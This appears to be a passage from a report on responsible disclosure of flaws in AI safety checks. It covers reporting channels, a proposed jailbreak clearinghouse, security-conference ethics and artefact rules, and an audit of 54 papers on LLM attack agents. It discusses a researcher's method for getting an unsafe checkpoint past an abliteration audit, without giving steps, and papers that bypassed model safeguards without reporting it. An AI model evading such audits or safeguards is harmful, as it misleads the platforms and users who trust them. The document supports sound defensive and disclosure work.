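CERT/CC may decline to coordinate or publish a report, generally because of the flaw's scope or severity or because CERT/CC could add little. An author would therefore have a better chance after showing that the evasion also works on other detectors, or that a platform relies on one of them. CERT/CC usually publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, so if there is no vendor, it would have to agree on another date with the author.

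CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines* ask for the exact software or model version affected, how the finder discovered the flaw, a demonstration or instructions, and any planned date of publication or presentation. An author could supply all of this for an evaded audit. If there is no released software, the published description could serve as the version. Authors who want to keep the evasion instructions private should first ask whether CERT/CC will consider the report without them, and who would receive them if they were sent.

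According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the US government agency CISA planned to launch its own reporting platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026 and to require it for all vulnerability reports to the agency after 17 November. People can still contact CERT/CC directly, but those who want CISA to act should use the new platform.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Security teams usually define a vulnerability by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Cattell and colleagues thought this definition too narrow for AI. Under their 2024 proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The vendor states the intent and scope in an extended model card, which also describes how well the model should perform and which limitations the vendor doesn't plan to fix.

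A finder submits examples that contradict a model card. The vendor checks whether the examples support the finder's claim, then whether the claim falls within the card's scope. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can also examine confidential data that the vendor doesn't want to show the finder. Organisers tried a version of this process at the hacker conference DEF CON 32, where participants received model cards and a panel settled disputes.

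Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector. In its card, the vendor promises certain error rates and lists a known way of disguising files that it has no plans to counter. A report of that disguise would be out of scope because the card already lists it.

Hurtado could have written a similar card for his audit, one that said it recognises ordinary abliteration, listed its error rates, and excluded owners who alter a checkpoint with knowledge of the audit. That exclusion would have made his own evasion a documented limitation instead of a flaw. A detector's developer can therefore avoid reports by excluding many kinds of attack, but users can see from each exclusion what the detector can't do. The appeal panel would add little in Hurtado's case, because he found the evasion and would also review the report. It would be more useful if someone else evaded the audit and he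 rejected their report.

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, doesn't depend on a model card. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. They refined the design with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, coordinators, incident databases and bounty platforms. People who report flaws wanted a short form and recipients wanted more detail, so FLARE-AI has only six required fields but can show up to 30, depending on the reporter's answers.

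It begins with three yes-or-no questions. For Hurtado's evasion, the answers would be:

1. **Has the flaw already caused harm?** No, as far as anyone knows.
2. **Could someone with bad intentions use it?** Yes, to pass off an unsafe checkpoint as clean.
3. **Does it involve child sexual abuse material?** No. A yes would stop the submission and direct the reporter to specialist authorities.

These answers would probably make it a vulnerability report, so the form would accept it. Naming the affected system would be harder, because it could be the audit, the Qwen model that Hurtado altered, or a repository that might host the result. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the system named. If Hurtado entered the Qwen model, it might suggest Alibaba, and he would have to correct the list of recipients himself.

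He could do so through FLARE-AI, which sends one report to all the recipients a reporter selects from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. Longpre and colleagues developed this routing with CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face, among others. A single form could therefore reach both a coordinator and a major repository without Hurtado having to learn each organisation's rules. The steps for reproducing a flaw are optional, so he could leave them out, and he could state when he planned to publish. He could also download the report and send it himself, because FLARE-AI doesn't have to store it.

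Longpre and colleagues leave to future work flaws that spread through the supply chain, such as when people fine-tune a model and pass it on. Hurtado's evasive checkpoint was a fine-tuned copy of somebody else's model, so the current form may describe its origin poorly. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped improve the questions but couldn't show whether recipients would act on the reports. For now, FLARE-AI is a convenient way to deliver a warning, but there is little evidence about what happens after that.

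### A proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check who submitters are, accept reports year-round and grade them by a common standard. It would then notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish, pay them a bounty funded by the companies, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take. They see FLARE-AI as an early step toward this.

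A finder would no longer depend on one company to judge how severe its own flaws are. Companies would also learn of a shared weakness at the same time, which current NDAs may prevent. But the proposal assumes that companies will cooperate, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that companies may have a legal incentive not to. A record that a company knew of a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence, so the company may prefer not to acknowledge a report at all.

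A clearinghouse would have to notify repositories and detector authors, as well as the companies that fund it, and set an embargo that doesn't depend on a fix before it could handle an evaded audit. Its staff might also give such reports a low priority, since the companies paying for the bounties would mostly care about their own models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed limits on NDAs would fit this case better. Finders would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period. Similarly, a detection paper would report the failure and its measurements but keep the steps for evading detection confidential.

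The clearinghouse would then have to decide whether to store the evasion recipe. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws could attract attackers. A recipe with no known fix would stay useful to them longer than most flaws would. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by accepting only a description of the failure and leaving the recipe with its author until a recipient shows a need for it.

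## What do conferences require, and do papers comply?

Authors can publish without using any reporting channel, but a conference can reject a paper if its authors haven't explained how they handled its risks. The four leading computer security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). All four had ethics rules for 2026 and reserved the right to reject papers that didn't follow them. These rules mostly require authors to write about harm. Papers from a neighbouring field suggest that many authors write about harm without taking concrete steps to prevent it.

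### The Menlo Report

Most of the rules refer authors to the Menlo Report, ethical guidance for research on information technology that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It has four principles. Respect for persons means not violating people's rights, such as the right to give informed consent before becoming part of an experiment. Beneficence means weighing the harm that research may cause against the good it may do. Justice concerns who bears the harm and who gets the benefit. The fourth principle is respect for law and public interest. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) places the disclosure of vulnerabilities under this principle.

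The principles can conflict. Suppose publishing an evasion recipe would help researchers build better detectors, but would expose one repository's users to unsafe checkpoints in the meantime. Beneficence might favour publication if the better detectors eventually protected more people than the recipe harmed. Respect for persons might count against it, because the repository's users never agreed to the risk. USENIX, which runs the USENIX Security conference, tells authors in this position to explain which course they chose and why.

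Conferences began to police research ethics more actively after researchers experimented on Linux kernel developers without their consent. When reviewers flag a paper, IEEE S&P's research ethics committee now examines it and can recommend rejection.

### What the 2026 rules required

For 2026, USENIX required every paper to include an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". Unless they could justify another approach, authors had to:

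1. Identify everyone the research might affect, including companies, society at large and the researchers themselves.
2. Describe how the research and its publication could affect each of them, now and later, and which ethical principles apply. Violations of rights count as harm even if nobody suffers a tangible loss.
3. List the harms they had reduced, how they had reduced them, and the harms that remained.
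4. Explain why they decided to do the research and why they decided to publish it.

USENIX said that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it. It told authors not to pick a decision first and then look for an argument to support it, and not to assume that the ethical analysis of a similar earlier paper applied to theirs. Approval from an institutional review board (IRB), which reviews an institution's research on people, was not enough either, because USENIX doesn't expect these boards to understand security research well. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), written in response to the new requirement, suggests that ethics discussions in the field often fall short because authors may not realise what their work could lead to.

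The other conferences required less. IEEE S&P required an ethics section in every paper, but the section could be just the word "None". ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* for CCS required an ethics appendix only from papers with potential ethical concerns, and told authors who were unsure to include one. CCS follows USENIX Security's 2026 policy for detailed guidance. According to Happe and Cito, NDSS told authors to "proactively anticipate and address potential negative consequences" of both doing and publishing their research.

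The table combines the calls for papers with Happe and Cito's comparison, which supplies the whole NDSS column. "Conditional" means that a rule applies only to some papers or is only a recommendation.

| 2026 rule | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | Required | Required, but may say "None" | Conditional | Conditional |
| Stakeholder analysis | Required | No rule | Conditional | No rule |
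| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
| Mitigations | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Dual use | Conditional | No rule | Conditional | No rule |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

The disclosure rules apply when researchers find a vulnerability. USENIX expected them to report it immediately unless they had strong reasons to wait. It also expected them to state whom they had told and the outcome. IEEE S&P required disclosure by the rebuttal deadline, when authors' answers to reviewers' questions are due.

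Both rules are written for cases where somebody is responsible for the affected system. USENIX gives the example of a manufacturer, and suggests a coordinator such as CISA when a repair involves many organisations. The IEEE S&P rule covers vulnerabilities in deployed systems. As far as anyone knew, no platform had deployed Hurtado's audit, so he could probably have satisfied either conference by explaining this. Neither rule clearly required him to write to repositories or to the developers of similar detectors.

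### Changes for 2027

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has added a rule for 2027 that fits a detection paper better. Authors who develop new tools or technologies, including new modes of attack, should discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. This would cover Hurtado's evasion even though no vendor's product is at fault. Authors now enter their ethics disclosures in a field on the submission form and add them to the paper as a section if it is accepted.

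USENIX's preliminary call for 2027 strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. USENIX expects most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, and it wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on work with new or substantial risks. A paper that introduces a way to evade a safety test probably carries such risks, so its author would be wise to write the appendix anyway. Reviewers can ask for more information if the discussion of ethics is inadequate, and can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

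### Rules on sharing artefacts

Conferences also want authors to share their artefacts, meaning the code, data, models and other materials behind the results. This can conflict with withholding an unsafe checkpoint.

USENIX Security had the strictest rule in 2026. Authors had to share all the artefacts that reviewers needed to evaluate the paper, and list them in an "Open Science" appendix. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, the conference could immediately reject a paper if its authors failed to share them, even after conditionally accepting it.

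Authors could withhold artefacts because of licensing restrictions, to protect the people they had studied, or to stop others from misusing an attack "before defenses are deployed". The last exemption is unclear when an evasion has no known repair. Reviewers would have had to decide whether it lasted indefinitely or didn't apply at all. The USENIX call for 2027 avoids this problem by accepting "adversarial risk" as a reason for withholding artefacts, without mentioning future defences.

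Under USENIX's 2026 call for artefacts, authors could withhold something only if the reviewers accepted their reason. Otherwise, they had to hand it over or lose the paper's acceptance. Authors whose reason was accepted still had to publish everything that wasn't sensitive. USENIX recommended storing sensitive items under restricted access in an archive such as Zenodo, which would preserve them and let the authors control who received them. Authors who restricted harmless artefacts in the same way would lose their acceptance.

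These rules would have required Hurtado to publish his audit code and list of checkpoints, which he offers only on request. They would probably have let him withhold the attack code and perhaps the evaded weights, although a reviewer might have asked why he withheld the weights after publishing the method for producing them.

A conference can also review artefacts that are never made public. At USENIX Security, at least two members of the artefact committee review each submission, which can include models and embargoed exploits. They must keep it confidential and delete it afterwards. Authors who can't publish an artefact can still ask the committee to reproduce their results with it, which would allow confidential replication of results that depend on an unsafe checkpoint.

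The 2026 rules were awkward for an author who wanted this kind of review. As a condition of acceptance, the call for papers required anything supplied at submission to remain publicly available, so an author with an unsafe checkpoint would have had to rely on the separate provision for restricted access. The 2027 call is clearer, asking authors to give reviewers all their artefacts if possible and to state which ones they will not make public.

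The other conferences put less pressure on authors to publish artefacts. IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to provide them, so withholding a checkpoint doesn't require an exemption. ACM CCS's *Call for Artifacts* for 2025 also strongly encouraged public release and let the committee evaluate private artefacts. CCS then adopted an open-science policy for 2026. NDSS authors can submit artefacts for evaluation after acceptance or a request for revisions, and secartifacts' *Call for Artifacts* lets them choose which badges to apply for.

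### An audit of 54 papers

Happe and Cito studied how papers discussed ethics before most of these rules existed. The papers covered systems in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a cyberattack. Security professionals use such systems to test networks with the owner's permission, but anyone who obtains one can use it to attack a network without permission.

Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 215 candidates, 35 of which met their criteria. They then looked through 186 later works that cited two early, widely cited papers from that group, and added 19 more. All 54 papers date from 2023 to 2026, and each presents a working attack system with test results. They excluded benchmarks and chatbots that only give advice.

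Happe scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report and the conference rules, and discussed difficult cases with Cito. A paper could address most points explicitly, partially or not at all, and some points didn't apply to every paper. Two language models then scored the papers with the same instructions, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

| What the authors reported | Papers | Share |
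|---|---|---|
| Protecting the experiment from accidents | 49 | 91% |
| Recognising dual use | 31 | 57% |
| A separate ethics section | 20 | 37% |
| A concrete mitigation | 8 | 15% |
| Weighing harms and explaining the decision | 4 | 7% |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards, with no report to its provider | 9 | 17% |
| Releasing the code | 21 | 39% |
| Printing attack prompts but not releasing the code | 6 | 11% |
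| Withholding or gating the code for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Nothing about whether the code is available | 23 | 43% |

About four times as many papers recognised dual use as offered a concrete mitigation. Happe and Cito counted a mitigation as concrete if a paper disclosed a vulnerability or a bypass, restricted release for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to language models. By this definition, 15% of papers offered one. The share rises to 33% if general advice, such as hardening a network, also counts, and to 70% if silence about the code is also treated as a deliberate precaution. The gap therefore depends heavily on the definition, but the strict definition is more useful here because general advice does little to protect against the particular system a paper introduces.

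Of the 31 papers that mentioned dual use, 7 had a concrete mitigation, compared with 1 of the other 23. With so few papers, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so it is not clear that authors who recognised the danger were more likely to do something specific about it.

The nine papers that bypassed safeguards come closest to a missed disclosure, since each model had a provider that could have acted on a report. Three papers described contacting providers about dangerous capabilities, but none reported telling a provider about a bypass. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see bypasses as a routine by-product of their experiments, and trace the practice to the two early papers they used for their search, one of which they wrote.

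Happe and Cito's audit measures what authors reported. Some authors may have notified a provider without mentioning it, and others may have described precautions they never took. Happe and Cito therefore treat a missing item as a gap in reporting and don't accuse anyone of misconduct. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the results are a baseline and can't show whether the rules work.

The results may not apply to detection papers, because a way to evade an audit matters only if somebody relies on the audit, while an attack system is dangerous as soon as someone runs it. Hurtado would also score too well, since withholding the evaded weights would probably count as a concrete mitigation even though readers can still follow his method.

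Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by documenting stakeholders and possible harms. In their reading, an earlier study of impact statements at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also found that a norm alone doesn't make authors deal with harm. They want conferences to ask explicitly what authors disclosed and how defenders can protect themselves. They also want authors to discuss how better models could change the risks, since only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that future models would make their systems easier to abuse.

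### Checking Hurtado's ethics statement

USENIX's 2026 rules did not apply to Hurtado's July 2026 paper because the last submission deadline was in February. The rules are still a useful checklist, and the 2027 call continues to recommend them. The comparison below doesn't predict what reviewers would have decided.

| USENIX's 2026 requirement | Hurtado's statement | What a fuller statement would add |
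|---|---|---|
| Appendix called "Ethical Considerations" | Has an appendix under another title | The required title, since the wrong one could lead to rejection without review |
| Stakeholders | Names platform and registry operators, and mentions vendors' users | Companies that choose a checkpoint because it passed, developers of related detectors, publishers of the original models, and Hurtado himself |
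| Ethical principles | Weighs benefits against harms without naming a principle | Who would bear the harm, and whether they could protect themselves |
| Possible harms | Acknowledges that the recipe helps attackers | What could happen after an unsafe checkpoint passes, now and if a platform adopts the audit |
| Mitigations | Withholds the weights and harmful answers | What withholding the weights achieves when the recipe is public |
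| Remaining harms | Doesn't list them | Readers can repeat the evasion, and nobody has a repair |
| Decision to do the research | Doesn't discuss it | Why the audit needed a test against an informed attacker |
| Decision to publish | Argues that the defensive value exceeds the uplift | Why readers need the full recipe as well as the result |
| Disclosure | Explains why he sees no duty to notify a vendor | Whom he told or asked, and what they answered |
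| Researchers' wellbeing | Doesn't discuss it | Whether anyone read the harmful answers, and with what precautions |

The statement is strongest on publication and disclosure, where Hurtado gives reasons that readers can examine and dispute. Some of the gaps would take only a sentence to fill. For example, a guard model labelled the answers, so perhaps nobody had to read many of them, but Hurtado doesn't say.

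Listing the stakeholders would take the most work. One is a company that downloads a checkpoint because it passed the audit. Hurtado's experiments couldn't have harmed this company, because he uploaded nothing. Publication could warn it not to rely on a pass, but could also help someone get an unsafe checkpoint past the audit. Companies that see the warning can run their own tests, so the remaining harm would fall on those that don't see it, probably smaller ones without security staff. Under the principle of justice, Hurtado would have to explain why it was acceptable to leave them with that risk.

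His statement is under 300 words, so a similar paragraph on each of the main groups would probably fit within USENIX's one-page limit. He could write most of it after finishing the research, but the disclosure entry could include responses from repositories and detector developers only if he had asked them before publishing.
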